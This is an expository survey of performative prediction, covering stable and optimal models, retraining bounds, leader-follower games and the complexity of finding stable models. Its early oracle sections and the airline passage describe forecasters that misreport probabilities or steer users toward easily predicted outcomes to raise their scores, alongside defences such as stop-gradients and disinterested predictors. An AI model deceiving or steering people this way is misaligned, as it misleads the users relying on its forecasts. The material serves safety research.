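Whether a system ends up with stable or optimal reports depends on how training uses the score. Suppose that an oracle in the coin example sees X = +1 and currently reports 83.3 percent, the optimal value. Heads then come up 76.7 percent of the time. Five training methods treat this situation differently:

| Method | Effect at a report of 83.3% | Where it leads |
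|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Moves the report to 76.7% | 75%, the fixed point |
| Gradient steps on observed outcomes | Lower the report on average | 75%, the fixed point |
| No-regret learning | Finds that 76.7% would have scored better on the same tosses | 75%, the fixed point |
| Policy gradients | Find that nearby reports are followed by lower scores | 83.3%, the optimal report |
| Value learning | Finds that no other report is followed by a higher average score | 83.3%, the optimal report |

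Retraining sets each report to the belief that the previous report produced, so it can stop only where f(p) = p. A gradient step moves the report in the direction that would have raised the score on the toss that just happened. The calculation treats that outcome as fixed, so it leaves out the report's effect on it. Averaged over tosses, the update equals the stop-gradient step, so this method is a form of the repeated gradient descent described earlier.

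No-regret learning compares the system with the best of a set of hypothetical experts. These experts have access to the system's reports and the resulting probabilities, but their own reports do not affect the outcomes. When the system reports p, the best expert therefore reports the resulting probability, f(p). With squared error, the system's average regret at p is (p − f(p))², so regret vanishes in the long run only if the reports become accurate. Minimizing regret would instead lead to optimal reports if each expert were scored on the outcomes its own report would have caused.

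Policy gradient methods vary the system's reports at random and make the ones that score well more frequent. They reinforce a report that scores well because it made the outcome more predictable just as much as one that scores well because it was accurate. Value learning methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the average score that follows each report and pick the report with the highest estimate. With enough trials, those estimates approach S(p, f(p)).

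Selection between systems can also reward steering even when training each system does not. If a developer trains many oracles with gradient steps and keeps the training settings that produced the highest total score, the search favours settings that lead oracles to influence outcomes in ways that raise their scores. Treutlein and Hudson therefore warn that a search over training methods can bypass a stop-gradient.

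Developers already train forecasters with reinforcement learning. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a language model of 14 billion parameters. The model gives a probability for a future event, and its reward is minus the squared error. This reward favours only accuracy if nobody acts on the forecasts during training, but it also favours influencing the outcome if people do.

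### A test with simulated decisions

Asking for a separate forecast for each action the user could take does not avoid the problem, because the forecasts influence which action the user takes. Hudson explains this with an example from earlier work on decision markets. A user wants success, which has a 50 percent chance under action A and a 25 percent chance under action B. If the system reports both chances honestly, the user picks A, and the log score averages −0.69. If it reports only 20 percent for A, the user picks B, and the average rises to −0.56 because the outcome of B is easier to predict. Since the user never takes A, nobody finds out that its forecast was false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reaches a similar result for forecasts that depend on observed features. Conditioning on suitable features guarantees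 that a correct forecast exists, but the usual proper scoring rules still generally fail to reward it.

Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The models forecast the outcome of each action, and a simulated user chose an action at random but was more likely to pick one with a better predicted outcome. When the gradient included the effect of the forecasts on this choice, the models became very accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving.

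Hudson then took models that had already learned to steer and removed the gradient that ran through the user's choice, which amounts to adding a stop-gradient. This reduced the steering. Hudson also tried generating two different forecasts from the same model and scoring each by how much it beat the other, which reduced steering faster and further. An action that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so promoting it gives neither forecast an advantage over the other. The experiment supports the idea that removing the steering term removes the incentive to steer. But because Hudson built that term into the training directly, the experiment does not show how often a system would learn to steer without it.

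### Choosing among fixed points

Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons for preferring an oracle with a stop-gradient to one that maximizes its achieved score. First, its reports match its beliefs, so people have better information when they make decisions. Second, accurate reports allow people to restrict the oracle to questions that have a single, safe fixed point.

The other reason is that the oracle does not choose among several fixed points to improve its score. In the bank example, retraining from any report below 60 percent leads to 10 percent, and retraining from any report above 60 percent leads to 90 percent. The starting point determines the result, and the system has no incentive to favour either one. Retraining may still lead to a bank run, and Treutlein and Hudson think it would be safest to ask an oracle only about things it cannot influence.

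*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger design on the same idea. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training may reward or select it for the consequences of its answers. This rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of the model, so developers may not pick whichever version scores best after deployment. The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, including what would happen if someone published the answer q. A publishable answer has to be a fixed point, meaning that the predictor still gives q after taking the publication of q into account.

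If there are several such answers, separate software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If there are none, the software looks for an answer that comes close. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a stop-gradient between predictions of the future and the beliefs that explain past data, so that errors in the predictions cannot change those beliefs. They have not yet shown whether this is enough to satisfy their formal version of the rule against rewarding consequences.

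That formal version addresses a kind of steering that accuracy cannot rule out. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could hold the number near 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever it is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat futures alike if they share the same past and were equally likely in advance. The ideal predictor that training is meant to produce obeys this symmetry, though a partly trained one may break it through its errors. In the example, any pull the ideal predictor exerts toward 10 must come with an equal pull toward −10, so it cannot aim for 10 from every starting point. It could still aim for 0,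 because 0 is its own mirror image.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that any rule for picking one fixed point leaves room for a capable system to influence the choice. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities C that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the chance of the event if the oracle reports the set C′. People may narrow the answer down to any part of C, and the resulting chance will still lie in C. There can be several such sets, but one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle has to report that one. If its answer has no influence, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

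For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people respond, Heitzig shows that the oracle can report a range. The range runs from the event's probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If a bank run would be 70 percent likely without a forecast and repeated forecasting would settle at 90 percent, the oracle reports 70 to 90 percent. This removes the choice, but the answer is less precise and may leave out other fixed points, such as the one at 10 percent. Training an oracle to report ranges is also harder, because proper scoring rules do not easily extend to sets of probabilities.

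## How far apart stable and optimal models can lie

If stable and optimal models always lay close together, it would hardly matter which one a learner aimed for. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between them in 2020. It uses one new constant, L_z, which is how fast the loss changes with the data: moving a data point by a distance of 1 changes any model's loss by at most L_z. If the loss is also γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

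‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

Unlike the retraining theorem, this result doesn't require ρ to be below 1. It only requires that a stable model exist.

### The proof, and what it implies for the loss

Let d be the distance between the two models, and score both of them on the data that the stable model brings about. The stable model is the best fit to those data and the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so the optimal model does worse there:

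DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) − PR(θ_PS) ≥ (γ/2)d².

Now keep scoring the optimal model, but switch to the data that it brings about itself. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the switch lowers its loss by at most L_zεd:

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ L_zεd.

Since PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PS), the left side of the first line is no larger than the left side of the second. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the bound. If the optimal model were far from the stable one, it would have a high loss on the stable model's data, and the shift in data it causes could not lower its loss enough to compensate.

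For strategic classification, Perdomo and colleagues turned this into a bound on the loss:

PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ,

where L_θ is how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Replacing one model with the other changes the loss by at most L_θd on fixed data, and the population's response changes it by at most L_zεd more. Putting in the bound on d gives the result.

The two inequalities in the proof also give a tighter limit. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

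PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ L_zεd − (γ/2)d².

The right side is largest at d = L_zε/γ, so the stable model's excess loss is at most (L_zε)²/(2γ). Halving the population's response cuts this limit to a quarter.

In the credit-scoring simulation, where γ is about 0.054, the loss of a model θ changes with the applicants' features at a rate of at most ‖θ‖. At ε = 0.01, the only value the retraining theorem covered, the stable and optimal models can differ by up to 37 percent of the length of the optimal model's parameter vector. Even so, if that length is 1, the stable model's excess loss is less than 0.001.

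Similar bounds hold in other settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that the limit on the distance becomes 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)) in the variant of the framework with memory. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the learner can add a penalty for moving away from its starting model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, with a suitable penalty, retraining converges to a model whose excess loss is at most on the order of √ε/(1 − ε). *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) bounds the gap for a learner that guards against errors in its estimate of the data. The paper calls this gap irreducible because it does not depend on which algorithm the learner used to reach the stable model.

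### A stable model that is the worst available

The limit on the distance is useful only if it is smaller than the range of models the learner can choose from. It is not in the example by Miller and colleagues in which retraining converges to the worst model. The data consist of a single point, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθ·z + (γ/2)‖θ‖².

Substituting εθ for z gives the performative risk,

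PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖².

Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let the learner choose any θ of length up to 10. The risk is then −0.25‖θ‖², so the optimal models are those of length 10, with a risk of −25. The best fit to the data from θ is 0.75θ, so each round of retraining shrinks the model by a quarter. A learner that starts at the edge of the range begins with an optimal model and then makes it steadily worse:

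| Round | Length of deployed model | Its loss | Loss of the refitted model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −25.0 | −28.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | −4.4 | −5.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the refitted model moves the data and raises the loss by more. Retraining converges because ρ is 0.75, which is below 1. Its limit, θ = 0, is the only stable model, and it has the highest loss after deployment of any available model.

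The 2020 bound does not rule this out. The loss changes with z at a rate of ‖θ‖, which is at most 10, so L_z is 10 and the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15. Every permitted model is within 10 of 0, so the bound excludes none of them. The tighter limit on the loss is more informative here because it allows an excess of 28.1, close to the actual 25. If the learner could choose models of length up to 100, the excess would be 2,500.

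Three features of the example cause this. First, the same movement of the data changes the loss more when θ is larger, because θ multiplies z in the loss. Second, the data move in the direction that lowers the loss. If they moved the other way, to −εθ, the risk would be (γ/2 + εβ)‖θ‖² and the stable model would be optimal. Third, the data respond strongly enough that the gain from moving them outweighs the curvature of the loss, which happens when ρ is above ½.

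How often do real losses share these features? It helps to compare the example with squared error. With β = γ = 1, its loss equals

½‖z − θ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The first term is half the squared error of a forecast θ. The second is a reward for outcomes far from zero, which has no effect on retraining, just as a lender's penalty on defaults has none. Without the reward, the performative risk would be ½(1 − ε)²‖θ‖², and the stable model would be optimal. The danger of a large gap is therefore greatest for a learner that profits from the outcomes themselves, such as a video platform that earns money from watch time. If the loss is only squared error, it cannot fall below zero, so the gap cannot exceed the stable model's own loss.

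Caring only about accuracy does not always prevent the problem, however. Take the biased coin with no bias of its own (μ = 0) and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −½ to ½ so that forecasts stay between 0 and 100 percent. The performative risk is ¼ − ½θ². The stable model always forecasts 50 percent and has a loss of 0.25, the highest of any model. If the learner instead announces that heads is certain whenever X = +1, heads comes up 87.5 percent of the time and the loss is only 0.125. (At X = −1 it announces tails.)

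The squared error behaves this way because the outcome is yes or no, which gives the loss the form found earlier:

¼ − 2θX(Y − ½) + θ².

This is the loss of Miller and colleagues plus a constant, with β = γ = 2 and X(Y − ½) in place of z. The gap can't grow without limit, though, because a constant forecast of 50 percent has a loss of ¼ on any data, and a stable model that fits its own data at least as well as that forecast has a loss of at most ¼.

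In this example, the stable model is the worst only if each extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by more than half a point. In lending, default risk probably responds less than that. In the Mexican credit card trial, cutting the interest rate by 30 points lowered default by 2.5 points. If a lender charged one more point of interest for each extra point of forecast risk, ε would be about 0.08. Forecasts that many people act on at once, such as a forecast of a bank run, could have a much larger effect. But Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world, so there are no measurements of how common strong responses are.

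### How the gap grows with the response

When the coin has a bias of its own, the distance between the stable and optimal models is

μ/(1 − 2ε) − μ/(1 − ε) = με/((1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)),

and the stable model's excess loss is

μ²ε²/((1 − ε)²(1 − 2ε)).

The table uses μ = 0.2 and again limits θ to between −½ and ½. The losses on heads and tails then differ by at most 1, so L_z = 1. Since γ = 2, the limit on the distance is ε.

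| Response ε | Stable θ | Optimal θ | Distance | Limit on distance | Excess loss, relative to the optimal model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.002% |
| 0.08 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.3 | 12.2% |

As ε goes to 0, both gaps vanish. The distance is then close to με and the excess loss close to μ²ε². The loss gap vanishes faster because performative risk is nearly flat around its minimum. At the rough figure for lending, ε = 0.08, the learner would lose about 0.2 percent by using the stable model. The excess loss grows quickly with stronger responses, and tripling ε from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies it by about 30. At 0.3, the optimal model assigns heads a probability of 1 when the true chance is 85 percent.

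### When stable and optimal models coincide

The 2020 bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is zero only if the population does not respond (ε = 0) or the loss does not depend on the data (L_z = 0). Kehrenberg and colleagues nevertheless cite it in their survey as the reason the two coincide under certain conditions. They also mention Piliouras and Yu's result that, when several learners share one population, the learners' stable and optimal models coincide if the response is location-scale and some further conditions hold.

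A more general condition for a stable model to be optimal comes from splitting a model's performative risk into the lowest loss achievable on the data it brings about and the model's excess over that loss. A stable model has no excess loss. If the data are equally hard to predict whichever model is deployed, the lowest achievable loss is the same for every model, so a stable model has the lowest possible risk.

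Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, proved that stable and optimal models coincide in a case where the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. In this case, the model shifts the average outcome by an amount that is linear in θ and smaller than the change in θ itself, and it does not affect how widely outcomes spread around that average.

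They then let the model change the spread as well. Suppose the average outcome is a + mθ and its standard deviation is b + sθ. With half the squared error as the loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½[(b + sθ)² + (a + mθ − θ)²].

The stable model makes the second square zero, because its forecast equals the average outcome. The optimal model accepts some misfit in exchange for a smaller spread. Kabra and Patel showed that, when m is below 1,

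PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) = PR(θ_PO) · s²/(1 − m)².

The formula is easier to see on a plot with b + sθ on the horizontal axis and a + mθ − θ on the vertical axis. As θ changes, the point moves along a straight line, and the risk is half its squared distance from the origin. The stable model is where the line crosses the horizontal axis, and the optimal model is the point on the line nearest the origin. These two points and the origin form a right triangle whose proportions depend only on the line's slope, which is determined by s and 1 − m.

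Suppose a video platform forecasts watch time and promotes videos with high forecasts. When it forecasts θ minutes, people watch for 10 + θ/2 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 + θ/10. The stable forecast is 20 minutes, which matches the average watch time it produces. The standard deviation is then 4 and the loss is 8. The optimal forecast is about 18.5 minutes, slightly below the 19.2 minutes people then watch on average. It lowers the standard deviation to 3.85 and the loss to 7.69, so the stable model's loss is 4 percent higher.

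The same effect on the spread matters much more if the average outcome follows the forecast closely. With m = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the stable model would have twice the optimal model's loss, because the learner could change its forecast a lot without adding much misfit. With m = −0.5, as in the travel example where longer forecasts keep drivers home, the difference would be only 0.4 percent. By Kabra and Patel's formula, retraining fails catastrophically only when s is large compared with 1 − m, although they describe such failure as happening under simple shifts.

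They also found a penalty that makes retraining converge to the optimal model. In the watch-time example, adding about 0.021θ² to the loss is enough. But to calculate the right amount, the learner has to know a, b, m and s, and with those it could calculate the optimal forecast directly. An ordinary penalty on large parameters can even move the retrained model further from the optimal one. In the coin example with positive ε, the optimal parameter is larger than the stable one, so the learner would have to add −εθ² to the loss, which rewards large parameters.

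Sampling error creates a second gap. Kabra and Patel proved that a learner that refits to N new data points each round never settles exactly on the stable model, even if the model affects only the average outcome. If each point has a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared distance from the stable model approaches 1/(N(1 − m²)). With N = 100 and m = 0.5, the expected squared distance is about 0.013, which raises the loss by only a third of a percent.

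### Gaps in simulations

Perdomo and colleagues reran their credit simulation with only two features so they could plot the performative risk of every model. Retraining ended close to the optimal model when ε was small, but oscillated and never reached a stable model when ε was large. Miller and colleagues' regression simulation showed the same pattern.

The gap can be as large as the whole profit when the learner sets prices. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated an airline with 100 products in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, a revised version of their paper on the decoupled risk landscape. The model θ lists how far each price is from a baseline price θ₀, and average demand for each product is z₀ − 1.5θ. The loss is −(θ₀ + θ)z, the negative of the revenue. They drew 1,000 samples at each step and repeated the simulation five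 times.

Repeated gradient descent converges to the prices θ = z₀/1.5, where average demand and revenue are zero, as in the earlier shop example. Methods that follow the full gradient converge to the optimal prices, where revenue is (z₀ + 1.5θ₀)²/6 per product. The 2020 bound doesn't limit the distance between the stable and optimal prices here, because the loss is linear in the prices and so γ = 0.

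The airline earns even more if customers respond to one set of prices and pay another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues call the best such pair of models the decoupled optimum and proved it has a strictly lower loss than the optimal model whenever the optimal model is not stable.

In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the learner could announce that heads is certain at X = +1, raising the true chance to 80 percent, while privately forecasting 80 percent. Its loss would be 0.160, compared with 0.1833 for the optimal model and 0.1875 for the stable one. By misleading people, the learner would improve on the optimal model by more than five times as much as the optimal model improves on the stable one.

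Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also tested a small neural network on the credit data. Neither the stable nor the optimal network has a formula, so they compared the accuracy of different training methods. That comparison does not show how far a stable network lies from an optimal one.

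## Whether the learner or the population moves first

The gap between stable and optimal models has a counterpart in game theory, where the outcome can depend on who moves first. Suppose a lender can weight an applicant's number of credit lines heavily or lightly. Applicants can open extra accounts to look better, but this is worth the effort only if the weight is heavy. Extra accounts make the feature less informative but not useless.

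| | Applicants change nothing | Applicants open extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight | Lender's loss 10, applicants' gain 0 | Lender's loss 16, applicants' gain 1 |
| Light weight | Lender's loss 12, applicants' gain 0 | Lender's loss 17, applicants' gain −1 |

The lender has a lower loss with the heavy weight whatever the applicants do. Applicants open extra accounts when the lender uses the heavy weight. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, since each is best given the other, and the lender's loss is 16.

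In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first, and the follower replies after seeing that choice. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best choice for a leader who foresees the reply, together with that reply. If a lender commits to the light weight, applicants change nothing, and the lender's loss is only 12. The commitment has to be binding, because once applicants have left their accounts alone, the lender could cut its loss to 10 by switching to the heavy weight. Applicants would then open extra accounts.

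### Stable and optimal models as equilibria

Retraining makes that switch. A lender that refits its model to the honest applicants chooses the heavy weight. After the applicants respond, refitting gives the heavy weight again, so that weight is stable even though the light weight is optimal.

The same holds in general if the learner picks θ and the population picks the data, with D(θ) as its best reply. In a Nash equilibrium, the data are D(θ) and θ is the best fit to them, so θ is stable. A learner that leads minimizes its loss on D(θ) over all θ, so it chooses an optimal model. Perdomo and colleagues identified optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria in strategic classification, and Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state both halves of the correspondence. (Kehrenberg and colleagues call the leader's solution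 a Nash equilibrium, but the lending game shows that it need not be one.)

When the population has only one best reply, a learner that moves first does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could commit to its own part of that equilibrium and get the same reply. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) allows several equally good replies and has the learner prepare for the worst of them. The learner can then do worse than in an equilibrium where the population happens to pick a milder reply.

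Leading gains nothing in a game of pure conflict that has a Nash equilibrium. Let L(θ, Q) be the learner's loss on data Q, and suppose the population wants this loss to be as high as possible. A Nash equilibrium (θ\*, Q\*) then satisfies

L(θ\*, Q) ≤ L(θ\*, Q\*) ≤ L(θ, Q\*) for all θ and Q.

If the learner commits to some other θ, the population can still pick Q\*, so the loss is at least L(θ\*, Q\*). An equilibrium exists if L is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the population's, and both choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Without an equilibrium, moving first is a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the player who shows their hand first loses.

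For example, let the loss be θ² + 2θq − q², where the population picks the number q. The population's most damaging reply to θ is q = θ, so the performative risk is 2θ², and θ = 0 is both stable and optimal. For a fixed q, the learner's best fit is θ = −q, so retraining flips between θ and −θ, as it did with the linear loss.

Few prediction problems are pure conflict. *Strategic Classification* (2015) gives the example of a good student whom a good college admits, which benefits both.

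### When the population has no aims

The population does not have to be a player. Each driver wants a short trip, but nobody chooses the overall traffic pattern, and the coin in the earlier example has no goals. In these cases, the second "player" is only a function that maps θ to D(θ).

The mathematics still works after this change. We can always define a player whose cost is the distance between the data it picks and D(θ), which makes D(θ) its best reply. Stable models are still Nash equilibria of the game between this player and the learner, and the optimal model is still the learner's best choice when it moves first. Anagnostides and colleagues use this connection to show that finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games. By contrast, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) notes that a leader in a finite game can compute its best commitment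 efficiently. To do so, the leader has to know the follower's payoffs, which a learner usually doesn't.

Conclusions that assume the population has preferences do not apply when the population consists of devices. A device cannot be better or worse off under one order of play, and it cannot foresee the next retraining and exploit it. The question of who moves first therefore arises only where people can plan ahead, as spammers, loan applicants and drivers sometimes do.

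### Spam filters and simultaneous moves

In early work on spam filters, the order of play depended on what each side knew. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) model an email provider and the senders as moving simultaneously, because providers do not publish the details of their filters. They consider a Stackelberg game, in which the provider moves first, more suitable when senders can learn about the filter before writing their emails.

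A Nash filter is a sensible choice only if the game has a single equilibrium. If there are two, and the provider prepares for one while the senders play the other, both may do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if the provider's penalty on large parameters and the senders' penalty for changing emails are strong enough. When all emails count equally, a product of the two penalty strengths above 1 is sufficient. This condition resembles ρ < 1 in the retraining theorem, since the first penalty adds curvature and the second weakens the response. In their tests, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the product was a factor of 4 below the threshold, but at a factor of 8 or 16 some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

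They also measured how much worse a filter performs when it is trained for a response that never comes. On one provider's emails, they scored filters by the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter. On unchanged emails, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 and the Nash version 0.924. When simulated senders made their equilibrium changes, the ordinary filter scored 0.912 and the Nash filter 0.925.

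Brückner and Scheffer compared the two orders of play on real emails. They trained filters on old messages and tested them on later ones, over 20 successive periods in each of four email collections. Their best Stackelberg filter significantly beat the Nash filter in 16 of the 80 comparisons and lost in 14. A second Stackelberg filter, which assumed a different cost function for the senders, won 17 and lost 33. The assumed aims of the senders thus mattered at least as much as the order of play. The spammers behind these emails had never encountered the tested filters, so the comparison shows which filters worked best on later spam but can't show which side moved first.

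*Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) adds a third case, in which the senders move first and the provider sees their new emails, without labels, before building the filter. Filters that corrected for the change in the emails hardly did better than ordinary ones. Brückner and Scheffer had thought this order went against the intuition behind adversarial learning. Ten years later, another group argued that this order arises naturally whenever the learner retrains quickly.

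### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the relative speed of updating decides who moves first. If an email provider keeps a spam filter in place for months, spammers write emails to get past it, and the provider can choose the filter with their response in mind. If the provider instead retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks a spammer gets that week depend on the filter retrained on the new emails. Spammers therefore do best by choosing emails that lead to a favourable filter, which makes them the first movers.

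Zrnic and colleagues cite a case in which researchers observed drivers on ride-hailing platforms logging off together. The apparent shortage raised fares, and the drivers then came back online.

In their model, the slower side updates once per epoch and the faster side updates τ times. As τ grows, the faster side gets closer to its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side in effect chooses first.

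There is a proven result for each order. A slow learner can vary its model slightly at random, wait for people to adapt, and move toward the variants with lower loss. If the performative risk is convex, the average excess loss over T epochs shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Cutting this bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many epochs. A fast learner only has to refit to the current data. Play then approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the population leads, provided that people learn from the payoffs of their choices after the learner has refitted.

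So being slow is not enough to lead. Repeated risk minimization is slow, since the learner waits for the population to respond, but it refits as though the data will stay where they are. If the process settles, the outcome depends on both speed and foresight:

| | Slower side foresees the reply or discovers it by experiment | Slower side only reacts to the current situation |
|---|---|---|
| Learner is slower | Optimal model | Stable model |
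| Population is slower | Population's Stackelberg equilibrium | Stable model |

### What reversing the order does to each side's loss

In the lending game, the lender's loss is 12 if it leads and 16 if the applicants lead. When the applicants lead, they open extra accounts because the lender will choose the heavy weight anyway. However, Zrnic and colleagues found that in two standard learning problems, both sides do at least as well when the population leads as when the learner leads.

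The first problem is linear regression. In a version with one feature, the true outcome is x plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Everyone can raise their x by up to 2 to get a higher prediction, θx, but this doesn't change their outcome. If everyone raises x by m, half the squared error averages, apart from the noise,

½[(1 − θ)² + m²θ²].

The best fit is θ = 1/(1 + m²), and people's predictions rise by mθ.

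| | Shift m | Model θ | Learner's loss, without noise | Rise in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Population leads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the learner moves first, people shift as far as they can for any positive θ. When people move first, they shift less because they foresee that a larger shift would make the learner rely less on the feature. If the largest possible shift is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

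The stable model here is also 0.2, because that is the best fit when everyone shifts by 2. Letting the population lead therefore produces a third outcome, which is neither stable nor optimal in the usual sense. The learner gains nothing by leading, because people's preferred response is also the worst one for the learner. For the learner, the game resembles pure conflict, in which following is never worse than leading.

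The result depends on people coordinating and on the learner being unable to add a constant to all its predictions. Since everyone shifts by the same amount, such a constant would cancel the shift completely, whoever led. Coordination matters because, when θ is 0.5, one person who shifts by 2 raises their own prediction by 1 instead of 0.5 and barely affects the model. If everyone does this, each person's prediction rises by only 0.4.

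The second problem, which uses logistic regression, avoids the first weakness. Only people in the unfavoured class can shift their features, so a constant cannot undo the change. Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides again do at least as well when the population leads as when the learner does. They simulated this case with 100 data points and 50,000 epochs, with the faster side making 200 updates per epoch. With a maximum shift of 2, both sides had clearly lower losses when the population led if 10 or 50 percent of people belonged to the favoured class. The difference disappeared in the long run when that share was 90 percent or the maximum shift was 1.

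In another set of simulations, people could shift any distance but incurred a penalty of (λ/2)m² for a shift of size m. When the penalty was small (λ = 1), both the learner and the population again did better if the population led. The advantage shrank as λ increased and disappeared at λ = 20 with a favoured share of 90 percent. Each simulated population acts as a single player, so the simulations do not test whether real people would coordinate. The losses also exclude the wider social harm of strategic behaviour.

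### How often to retrain

Choosing between stability and optimality therefore partly means choosing how often to retrain. A learner that wants the optimal model has to leave each model in place until people have adapted, because the data reflect D(θ) only then. It also has to try different models, because refitting alone can at best reach a stable one. If it retrains faster than people adapt, it no longer moves first, which helps it in the regression example and hurts it in the lending game.

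To choose its pace, the learner has to know how fast people adapt. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that large platforms can estimate this from the systems they already use to detect changes in their data. A navigation company whose drivers adjust within hours could release a new model every week and still lead, but a lender might have to keep each model for years to do the same. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people adapt at a fixed pace. If people could also choose their pace, and both sides wanted to lead, each would have a reason to wait for the other to move.

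## Whether stable models exist and can be found outside the simple case

The retraining theorem guarantees that a stable model exists when ρ is below 1, but existence alone requires much less. A stable model exists whenever the loss is convex in the parameters, the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the data change continuously with the model.

For a single parameter between 0 and 1 and a strongly convex loss, the 1954 argument about election forecasts proves that a stable model exists, with the refitted model in place of the election result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same for more parameters, and Kakutani's extension covers convex losses for which several models fit equally well. Neither theorem requires a limit on how strongly the population responds, so a stable model exists even at ρ = 10,000.

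A stable model may not exist if the parameters are unbounded. If the outcome is 1 + θ, where θ is the deployed forecast, and the loss is squared error, the best fit is always θ + 1, so no forecast is stable. If the learner may only choose forecasts from 0 to 10, then 10 is stable because it is the closest permitted forecast to the resulting outcome of 11, though it is still wrong by 1.

A stable model may also fail to exist when the data distribution does not change continuously with the model, as Perdomo and colleagues showed with a cut-off. Suppose a school uses one forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a pupil drops out. If θ is at least ½, the school steps in and the pupil stays (outcome 0). Otherwise the pupil drops out (outcome 1). The loss is squared error, so the best forecast for the observed data is the outcome itself, 0 or 1. But a forecast of 0 leads to outcome 1, and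 a forecast of 1 leads to outcome 0, so no stable model exists. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, with the highest possible loss, 1, each time. The optimal forecast is ½, with a loss of ¼, but retraining would replace it with 0.

### Strong responses

Fixed-point theorems show that a stable model exists but don't give a way to find it. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1.

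PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for a reason that a maze can illustrate. If a huge maze has one-way corridors and every room has at most one way in and one way out, someone who starts in a room with only a way out must eventually reach a dead end. But the route may pass through more rooms than any computer could check, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria in general games.

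The proof turns any fixed-point problem into a problem about retraining. Let the loss be

ℓ(z; θ) = ½‖θ‖² − θ·z,

and let deploying θ bring about the single data point z = g(θ), where g maps the permitted set into itself. The best fit to z is z itself, so retraining takes θ to g(θ), and the stable models are exactly the fixed points of g. For this loss β = γ = 1, so ρ is the fastest rate at which g can change.

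To get ρ close to 1, take any hard fixed-point problem T and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This g has the same fixed points as T. If T changes at a rate of at most K, then ρ is at most 1 + λ(K − 1). With K = 3 and λ = 0.01, for example, ρ is at most 1.02. But g then moves each model only a hundredth as far as T does, so the learner has to find the fixed point of g a hundred times as precisely.

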